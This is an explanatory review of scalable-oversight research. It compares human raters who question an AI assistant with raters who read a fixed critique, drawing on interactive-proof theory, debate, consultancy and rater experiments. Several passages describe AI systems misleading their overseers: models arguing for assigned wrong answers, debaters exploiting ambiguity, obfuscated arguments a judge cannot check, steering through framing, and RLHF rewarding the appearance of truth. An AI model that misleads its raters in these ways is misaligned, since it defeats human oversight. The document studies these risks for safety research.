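# Questioning an AI assistant or reading a fixed critique: how each affects human raters of AI output

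## Two ways to help a person judge an AI output

Companies that build AI models rely on people to judge whether the models' outputs are correct or good. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers also use human judgments to build filters that catch unsafe text and benchmarks that rank models. A person who makes these judgments is a *rater* (called a "judge" in studies of debate, a method described below). All these uses assume that human judgments, suitably pooled, are a valid guide to what a model should do. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that developers rarely test this assumption.

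Human judgment of AI outputs becomes less reliable as the outputs get longer and more specialised. Sometimes checking them takes too much expert labour. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and gives yes-or-no answers about which laws the company broke. An expert would have to read all the records to check the result, which would produce only one training label. In other cases, raters have plenty of time but still cannot judge the answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). If raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, which is different from being truthful (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*).

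*Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor knows less than the system. Most proposed methods use AI to help the supervisor. They remain largely a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, most of which compare ways for a rater to get help from an *assistant*, a model that may be the same one that produced the output.

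### One answer, two kinds of help

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril and a diuretic for high blood pressure asks a model whether he can take ibuprofen for a bad back. The model writes six paragraphs, mostly sensible advice about doses, food and when to see a doctor. But one sentence wrongly limits the concern about the combination to people who already have kidney disease. Taking ibuprofen with those two drugs can also injure healthy kidneys. A rater with no medical training has to decide whether this is a good answer.

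One kind of help is a *fixed critique*, a single text pointing out flaws in the output, which the rater reads but cannot question. Here it might include the objection that the fourth paragraph understates the danger to the kidneys. This helps the rater find a problem in a sentence they had no reason to check, but they must still decide whether to believe the objection. Suppose the critique also includes a false objection, that the dose in the second paragraph is too high. The rater now has one true objection and one false one, both written with equal confidence, and cannot ask what either is based on. Irving and colleagues anticipated that a model's objection could itself be wrong, and that someone would then have to point out the error.

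The other kind of help is *questioning*, in which the rater chooses what to ask the assistant and sees its replies before judging. The rater might ask what each of the three drugs does to the kidneys, and then why only people with kidney disease need to worry. Because the assistant can still see its original answer, it may well defend it. So the rater does a *reset*, clearing the conversation so that the assistant cannot see its earlier answers, and then asks which common painkillers a person on lisinopril and a diuretic should avoid. If the reply lists ibuprofen first and makes no exception for people with healthy kidneys, it conflicts with the original answer. Questioning meant to expose such contradictions, often by asking the same thing in separate conversations, is called *cross-examination*.

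The rater can infer from the contradiction that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Cross-examination would not expose a mistake that the model made in every conversation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that a similar tactic may not always succeed. In their medical example, people without clinical training accept only the advice that a model gives consistently across many different prompts.

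Questioning the assistant also requires more of the rater than reading the critique, which takes a minute. In the conversation, the rater had to send several messages and, more importantly, have an idea of what to ask. A rater who had never thought about kidneys might have asked about stomach ulcers instead and been reassured by an accurate reply.

### Three differences that are easy to run together

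The critique in this example was fixed and hostile to the output, while the assistant in the conversation was responsive and began by defending the output. If raters did better with the critique, nobody could tell from that comparison alone whether the hostility or the fixed format helped.

Both interactive help and fixed text can either criticize or defend an answer. For example, a rater can ask a critic for the grounds of each objection, and a fixed text can argue that an answer is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, raters read the model's written case for its own answer and could not reply to it. In the other, they chatted with a model.

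An assistant's honesty is also separate from whether a rater questions it or reads a fixed text it wrote. An ordinary assistant gives its own best answer, which is sometimes wrong. In some experiments, researchers instead instruct a model to argue for a particular answer whether or not it is right, which means arguing misleadingly when the answer is wrong.

An assistant that makes only true statements can still mislead a rater. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence shapes how an overseer interprets it, so a procedure may produce the correct verdict and still leave the overseer with a strategically chosen reading of the evidence. *Steering* means moving a rater's judgment by means other than good evidence, whether or not the assistant intends to. It includes this kind of framing as well as cruder cases. *Overreliance* means accepting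 the assistant's view when it is wrong, which can happen without steering. Recchia and colleagues describe two ordinary habits that produce it: automation bias (assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to contrary information) and confirmation bias (favouring whatever fits an existing belief).

### The standard experimental set-ups

If a task is so hard that nobody can check the answers, nobody can check whether either kind of help worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem called *sandwiching*, which uses a task on which a model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the result. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of the knowledge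 and skill the task needs, but does not reliably use them. The experts take no part until the end, and the non-experts may not consult them or read what they have written. The non-experts are thus in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human experts, except that here the experts can catch their mistakes.

The full design is demanding. Non-experts try repeatedly to align the model until they are satisfied, and only then do experts inspect the result. Bowman and colleagues simplified this in two ways. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they replaced the experts with an answer key to multiple-choice questions. The second change loses more than it seems to, because experts may not agree about real outputs. When Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers about mental health, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30,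 below the usual minimum of 0.40, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they are not much like the six paragraphs about ibuprofen.

Experimenters have also created the gap between rater and expert artificially. Michael and colleagues used questions about a short story that the rater could not read, and let the experts reveal brief quotations from it. The rater lacked information but might have been as clever as the expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that the lasting gap between people and very capable AI will probably also include reasoning and knowledge, which hiding a text does not imitate. They therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where rater and assistant see the same material, although they used weaker language models in place of human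 raters.

Within these designs three set-ups recur.

In *consultancy*, researchers take a question with two possible answers, assign one answer to a single model, and have the model argue for it to the rater as well as it can. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The rater usually asks questions before choosing, but in some versions only reads one fixed argument. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model deliberately misleads its raters half the time, rather than only sometimes, as a model trained with RLHF might. This makes the rater's task hard and, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for other methods to beat.

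In *open consultancy* the model argues for the answer it prefers. This is much closer to asking a chatbot for help, and Kenton and colleagues class the free conversation that Bowman and colleagues tested as similar to it. The term has two uses. Recchia and colleagues trace it to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who meant training the model with the evaluator's belief in its answer as the reward, so that it learns to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues, and later Recchia and colleagues, use it for any set-up in which the model picks its side, with or without such training. A model trained to convince is harder to judge, so good results with models not trained this way may not carry over.

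*Debate* adds an opponent. In the version that Irving and colleagues introduced, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a limit, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In most experiments, the researchers assign the two sides opposing answers. The rater need not ask any questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) treats ordinary debate and "interactive debate", in which the judge also questions the debaters, as separate protocols.

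| Set-up | Fixed or responsive | Attacks or defends | Own view or assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed critique | Fixed | Attacks the output | Usually the critic's own view |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | Responsive | Depends on what the rater asks | Own view |
| Consultancy | Usually responsive | Defends one answer | Assigned, wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | Either | Defends one answer | Own view |
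| Debate | Either | Each side does both | Usually assigned, one side wrong |

A debate, for example, differs from a chat in the number of speakers, the presence of an attack and the honesty of at least one speaker. So a difference in rater accuracy between the two cannot be attributed to the questions the rater asked.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

Most experiments report the share of cases in which the rater reached the right verdict. That figure mixes two abilities. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* the rater's accuracy in those cases, and *b* the rater's accuracy in the rest. Overall accuracy is then

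A = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Recchia and colleagues fixed *q* at 0.75 and told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. A rater who reads nothing and always sides with the model is right whenever the model is right (*a* = 1) and wrong whenever it is wrong (*b* = 0), so A = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. This rater has caught no errors, even though a score of 75% looks respectable, and the developer has learned no more than it would have by having the model grade its own answers.

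A rater who checks the answers, accepting 85% of the model's right ones (*a*) and catching 40% of its wrong ones (*b*), scores 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40, or just under 74%. A rater who accepts everything scores 75%. A rater beats deference only if *b* exceeds (1 − *a*)·*q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the model's accuracy. If the model is right 75% of the time, each percentage point lost from *a* takes three points of *b* to offset. If the model is right 90% of the time, it takes nine. Better models therefore make deference harder to beat, although their remaining errors are no less serious. Judging raters by *b* alone would not work either, since a rater who rejected everything from the 75% model would catch every error but score only 25%.

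So overall accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse. This happened with one form of help that Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The majority verdicts of three raters rose from 62.5% to 64.5% correct overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% correct on the questions the model had got wrong. The model was right about 63% of the time, so an 11.5-point gain on its right answers outweighed a 14.4-point loss on its wrong ones.

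The value of *q* also differs between set-ups. Consultancy fixes it at 0.5, so a rater who always agrees scores 50%, and overreliance is easy to see in the total score. In open consultancy *q* is the model's accuracy, which ranged from 71% to 88% across task types in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. A rater who scores 75% has therefore beaten blind agreement by 25 points in consultancy, but has fallen 13 points short of it in open consultancy if the model is right 88% of the time.

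## What follow-up questions can add in theory

To do better than accepting every answer, a rater has to catch wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. The main theoretical reason to expect questions to help comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined a kind of proof that takes the form of a conversation. A *prover* with unlimited computing power claims that a statement is true, and a *verifier* with limited computing power asks questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. The conversation is an *interactive proof* if an honest prover can nearly always get a true statement accepted, but no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false one accepted, whatever it replies. By analogy, the assistant is the prover and the rater is the verifier.

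### What each kind of proof can establish

Here, "modest" means that the number of steps the verifier takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (*polynomial time*). Three classes of yes-or-no question matter for the comparison.

- **NP** contains the questions for which a "yes" has a fixed proof that the verifier can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is such a proof: filling in the grid may be slow, but checking it is quick.
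- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. The obvious written proof would need a reply to every possible move by the opponent, then to every move after that, and would soon be too long to read.
- **NEXP** contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. The verifier could not read such a proof even once.

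By definition, a verifier who reads a fixed text can check only problems in NP. In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a verifier who questions a single prover can check every problem in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund then proved that questioning two provers who cannot confer extends this to NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than NP. PSPACE is very widely believed to be larger than NP too, but no one has proved it, so the advantage of questioning one prover over reading a text remains a conjecture.

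### Testing a claim with a secret choice

A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy, because the prover can write down the renumbering. It is much less obvious how to prove that they are not. Trying every renumbering would work, but a graph with 20 points has more than two quintillion of them. When Svensson taught the problem in *Computational Complexity* (2018), nobody knew of a fixed proof that a verifier could always check quickly.

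Questioning solves it in a few lines. In the version given by Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, the prover claims that graphs 1 and 2 are not isomorphic, and each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its numbering at random, and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the number of the graph it came from.
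3. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

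The verifier only has to shuffle numbers and remember a coin flip. It never compares the two graphs and needs no insight into them, which makes the result attractive for oversight. Arora and Barak give an everyday version in which a woman claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. A man who can't taste it can still test her by pouring the drinks in a random order while her back is turned and repeating this 50 times.

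### Why predictable questions add nothing

If the verifier makes no random choices, each question follows from the claim and the earlier replies, so the prover can write out the whole conversation beforehand. The verifier can then check that the transcript contains the questions they would have asked and ends in acceptance. The transcript is a fixed proof, so this verifier can check only claims in NP. Arora and Barak note that the same limit applies to a verifier who uses randomness but must never accept a false claim. Questioning therefore adds power only when the verifier uses randomness and tolerates some chance of accepting a false claim.

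Goldwasser and Sipser showed that the verifier can reveal each coin flip as soon as it happens instead of keeping it secret, adding at most two messages. For the graphs, the public version relies on counting. Two non-isomorphic graphs have, between them, twice as many distinct renumbered versions as two isomorphic ones (leaving aside graphs with internal symmetries). The verifier announces a random target, which the prover sees too late to prepare for. The prover must then find a version that hits the target, and is more likely to succeed when there are more versions to choose from.

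In the proof of Shamir's theorem, the verifier uses random questions to catch false claims. Suppose the prover gives a false total for an enormous sum. The verifier asks for a polynomial that summarises the sum with one variable left open. To stay consistent with the false total, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from *p* possibilities, the wrong polynomial gives the right value there with probability at most *d*/*p*, which is tiny when *p* is much larger than *d*. If the value is wrong, the prover has to defend a new false claim about a smaller sum. The rounds continue until the claim is small enough for the verifier to check directly.

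A question therefore adds most for a rater when the assistant could not have predicted it. "Are you sure?" and "What is your evidence?" are so predictable that the original answer could have dealt with them. In the ibuprofen example, asking why only people with kidney disease need to worry invites the defence that a persuasive text would already contain. A question asked in a fresh conversation about which painkillers suit someone on the two drugs is harder to prepare for.

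The argument assumes a prover that plans its whole defence, which an ordinary chatbot may not do. It also ignores differences in reading time, as long as the time stays within the polynomial limit. A text that answered every predictable question from a hundred different raters might be far too long for any of them to read, while a rater who asks only the two questions that matter saves hours.

### Resets and separated provers

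Two provers are more useful than one because the verifier can check them against each other. Arora and Barak compare them to two suspects whom the police interrogate in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither hears what the other is asked. The verifier asks one prover a series of questions and repeats one of them to the other. If the first prover has been adjusting its answers to fit the earlier questions, the two answers may well differ. To be safe, both provers must answer as if from a single huge table, fixed in advance, with an entry for every possible question. The verifier then tests the table by checking a few random entries.

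Resetting the conversation gives a rater something similar, since the model cannot tailor its new reply to its earlier ones. But copies of one model share its errors, so they can give the same false account without access to each other's replies.

The theorem holds even if the answers share errors, because it already allows for accomplices with an agreed story. The method compares answers and also checks them against a set of rules. Any table of answers that supports a false claim must break those rules in places where the verifier is likely to look. Nobody has such rules for medical advice, so a rater there can only compare answers, and a consistent mistake will pass that comparison.

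*Program checking*, an idea of Blum and Kannan's that Arora and Barak describe, is closer to a reset than the two suspects are. A checker tests one output of a program by running the same program on other inputs. The program remembers nothing between runs. The checker needs only one copy of it and need not trust any of its answers. For the graphs, the checker feeds in shuffled copies, and a program that was wrong about the original pair passes *k* such tests with probability at most 1/2^*k*. This works because shuffling perfectly hides which reply would support the original answer, whereas rewording a medical question hides much less.

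A rater can also be too quick to conclude from a contradiction that the main answer is wrong. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may contradict itself on a detail that doesn't affect whether its main answer is right.

### Debate and critiques in the same framework

Irving and colleagues also reached PSPACE, but with a judge that asks no questions. They replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems it could decide with help. If it only checks one answer, it can decide problems in NP. If an opponent may reply to that answer, it can decide problems at the next level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. With a polynomial number of turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE.

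Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers and how many of those are in the lower half, which also gives a count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. Bob says which, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. Apart from some addition and subtraction, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. An opponent who wants to find the lie chooses where the judge looks, whereas in an interactive proof the verifier looks at random.

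*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) places critiques in the same hierarchy. A rater without help has to find the flaws in an answer, which corresponds to NP and co-NP, its counterpart for "no" answers. A rater with a critique only has to recognise a flaw that a model has pointed out, which corresponds to the next level up. Judging critiques of critiques would correspond to the level above that.

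A fixed critique therefore differs from the fixed proof of complexity theory, because the proof comes from the party making the claim and the critique comes from a model looking for flaws in it. In theory, an answer with the best possible critique lets a rater settle more questions than the answer alone, though probably fewer than long questioning would. This assumes that the critic finds the decisive flaw if there is one, and that the rater can tell a valid objection from an invalid one. The rater with one true and one false objection to the ibuprofen advice fails the second condition, because they can't tell which is true.

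Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, brought questioning back into debate after trials with people in which dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. In the ibuprofen case, a debater might argue that a normal dose is safe and that a man with a bad back would take only a normal dose. The first claim might hold if "normal" means one tablet, and the second if it means several a day for two weeks, but no single meaning supports both. If the opponent challenges either claim, the debater picks the meaning that makes that claim true.

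Their remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant, and the copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate has since turned to. A dishonest debater must either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false claim, or give conflicting answers. In theory, this expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, just as adding a second prover does for interactive proofs. It also spares the human the hardest part of questioning, because the opposing model generates the questions and the judge sees only the revealing answers.

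### Obfuscated arguments

In the same trials, Barnes and Christiano found a problem they could not fix, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error, without either side knowing where the error is.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors neither debater knows. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test has a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge examines, from either side, looks sound.

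Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why one argument is much easier to check than the other. They were more worried about physics, where they thought a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and a judge could not tell it from an honest one. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. The debater ends up either defending something true or relying on many false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

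This weakens the case for questioning as well as for debate. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a rater who asks about 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of picking the wrong one. In the graph protocol, a false claim has a 50% chance of failing each round, and in Shamir's the chance is close to 100%. Those protocols work because their designers found a way to make one error show up almost everywhere, which doesn't happen in ordinary arguments. An honest assistant may not be able to help either, because the theorems assume a prover with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such power, debate can establish only what lies in a class called MA. In MA the prover sends one message and the verifier makes a randomised check of it, so the rater would be doing almost the same thing as checking a fixed text.

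Later theory has solved some of these problems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially many. The same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with obfuscation. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only on average over cases, and for a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work used. The 2026 protocol guarantees that, even in the worst case, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. These papers make real progress on what the models must be able to compute, but they leave open how well the human judges.

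### When the verifier makes mistakes

Irving and colleagues saw the human judge as the weak point from the start. People favour conclusions they already believe, and they may have to judge steps full of words they do not understand, or follow a debate of 100 statements while keeping only three in mind. The theory implies that once judging ability passes some threshold, the only practical limit is the models' capacity. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are above that threshold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, far below the near-certainty of the theorems, although the debaters may also have been at fault.

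Most formal work sets the matter aside by treating human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead model a verifier who makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries out the check properly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that they do so. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

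1 − c(1 − q)

If the assistant always replies adequately, a true claim passes with probability at least *c*. In the graph protocol, *q* is 1/2. If a rater carries out 90% of checks properly, a false claim survives one round with probability up to 0.55, and ten rounds with a probability of still only about 1 in 400. But a true claim may survive all ten rounds only 35% of the time, because one slip is enough to reject it. If the rater instead allows up to two failures in ten, and the slips are independent, at least 93% of true claims pass, but up to 10% of false ones may too.

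More questions are therefore not always better. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the person makes a mistake in 1.5% of checks at first, and slightly more often as they tire. The targets are to accept no more than 10% of false claims and reject no more than 20% of true ones. The bounds guarantee that both targets are met only for reviews of 2 to 11 checks.

Zhang and colleagues also compare several small checks with one large one. Multiplying two big matrices by hand is an exact test of a claimed product, but people make mistakes. A smaller check multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. It misses a false product at most half the time and takes much less work. With the same total effort, five small checks let through at most 3.3% of false claims, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, but they also reject a few more true claims. However, Zhang and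 colleagues assumed the figures for mental effort, and if the full multiplication takes half the effort they assumed, it meets the targets too. No people took part, so it isn't known which assumption is closer to the truth.

Zhang and colleagues' most useful result for raters is a way to limit an assistant's influence over follow-up questions. An assistant's replies affect what the rater asks next, so a misleading assistant could draw the questions away from a flaw. To prevent this, they fix in advance the probability that each question will be a random check rather than a follow-up. Suppose a conference organiser is checking a timetable against ten requirements, and picks one at random half the time. If the timetable breaks even one requirement, it has at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing each round, however the assistant steers the rest of the conversation, provided the organiser carries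 out the checks correctly. This protection is weak per question and requires a complete list of things to check, which the man asking about ibuprofen doesn't have.

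## What raters do with one fixed critique

A fixed critique gives the rater the flaws the critic found, which are part of the list that random checks require. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether critics find the important flaws and whether raters can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

Raters could not question the assistant in any of the experiments in this section. The results can show whether a given text improves judgment compared with no text or a different text, and whether it helps when the model is right, when it is wrong, or both, but not whether the same raters would have done better by asking questions. Some of the texts argue against an answer and others argue for it, while the most successful one does neither.

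### Early work on summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had people look for flaws in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and the passages were perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight short critiques by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

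People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. A higher count alone proves little, because someone who flags flaws indiscriminately will also list more. Saunders and colleagues therefore included summaries whose writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. People with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without. The writers of these summaries also judged whether each listed flaw was valid, and the valid share was almost the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%).

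However, the number of invalid objections also rose, because their share stayed steady as the total grew. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the same figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. People with critiques gave the model's own summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, while people without gave them 5.6, but nobody knew the correct rating, so it is hard to say whether critiques made the final ratings more accurate. Saunders and colleagues first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF, but found that task harder to work with.

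They also found that their models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to point out the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. In 2022, human critiques were still helpful more often than the best model's.

Two years later this was no longer true for code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in programs that ChatGPT had written. To get training data, they paid contractors to plant a subtle bug in a program, describe it as if they had caught it in a review, and rank several critiques of the program. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT.

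CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Their search method can trade thoroughness against false claims, but they did not know which balance would help raters most. The ibuprofen example, in which the rater gets one true objection and one false one, is therefore fairly ordinary.

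To see what people add, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's reviews but more than people's. At the same rate of false claims, contractors working from CriticGPT's critique were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

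Experienced raters can therefore filter out some bad objections. But these raters had most of an hour and could run the code and check the manuals, while someone judging medical advice has no comparable way to test it.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, and some second raters may have accepted a false objection.

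The models in both studies are now several generations old, and the research question has changed. Once a model finds more errors than the people it is helping, it is no longer enough to show that it helps them. Later researchers ask whether people and a model together can do better than either alone, which they call *complementarity*. They compare raters' verdicts with known answers and report results separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. McAleese and colleagues had warned that a single critique might be much weaker than a procedure that can explain problems to the user.

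### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines which parts of a model's written fact-check help a rater. Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate. A separate group of trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct verdicts.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and took the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. Over all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only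 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore used the assistant's verdict for the other sentences and studied how to help people with these 280.

They split raters into ten groups of about 72. One group saw none of the assistant's output, and each of the others saw a different selection from it. All raters could search the web themselves. The table gives results for three groups.

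| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw everything gained about 15 points where the model was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who saw only the search results and quotations got roughly half the gain and lost nothing. (Their small improvement where the model was wrong was not statistically significant.)

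One likely reason is that the model could collect sound evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotations has to reach their own conclusion, which may be right. Jain and colleagues accept that this complicates their measure of overreliance, because a wrong verdict does not make everything in the text misleading.

The other groups' results are harder to interpret. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy where the model was wrong, but showing it with a confidence score did. Search results without selected quotations made no difference. Another group read two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a debate with one turn each. These raters did not overrely on the model, but they did not benefit from it either, scoring 64.9% overall. This text was twice as long as the next longest, and Jain and colleagues suspect that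 the raters ignored it.

The problem occurred even though the instructions told raters that the assistant made mistakes and the display repeated the warning. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than raters without help on the sentences the model had got wrong.

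The result for quotations is encouraging but tentative. Their overall gain over no help has a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine such comparisons. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be almost one in five. Quotations also did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds of help.

Raters' experience also matters. In a third round, raters from the same pool, now more experienced, scored 74.1% without help on the same 280 sentences, slightly better than the less practised raters had scored with quotations. Quotations now made no significant difference, and showing raters the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

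This also affects the main result for people and model combined. Using the model's verdicts where it was confident and pooled human verdicts elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But the unaided raters came from the first round, while many of those who saw quotations could have practised in earlier rounds. In the third round, where both groups had experience, the figures were 90.3% and 90.5%. Both were higher than the model's 87.7%, so adding human verdicts improved accuracy, but showing raters quotations made almost no difference.

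### Showing two possible answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project that Jain directed, covered a broader range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions about long stories, graduate-level science and obscure facts, as well as transcripts in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was GPT-5-mini, which is much more recent than the models in the studies above.

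On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority verdicts of ordinary online workers. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect system for deciding whom to trust could have added no more than about nine points to the model's accuracy, and the best real system added 0.4.

Xu and colleagues showed 46 people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items on which the model was least confident. Accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the items the model got right, but the change from 19.3% to 24.6% on the items it got wrong was not significant. When the researchers pooled three people's answers to each item, the overall gain shrank to about three percentage points.

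Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, and in one sense it clearly was, because people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But accuracy on those items did not fall, whereas it did for DeepMind's raters who saw the full output. This is probably because the items were so hard that people without help usually got them wrong too. The suggestions mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. An assistant can lower accuracy more when raters would have done well without it.

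Xu and colleagues read through individual items and found that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easy to check. A person who had missed a detail in a long story could find it once the model suggested what to look for. On tedious puzzles, people seemed to take the suggestion as a shortcut instead of working through the problem. On some of the logic and science questions, the right answer was the model's second suggestion, but people stuck with the first.

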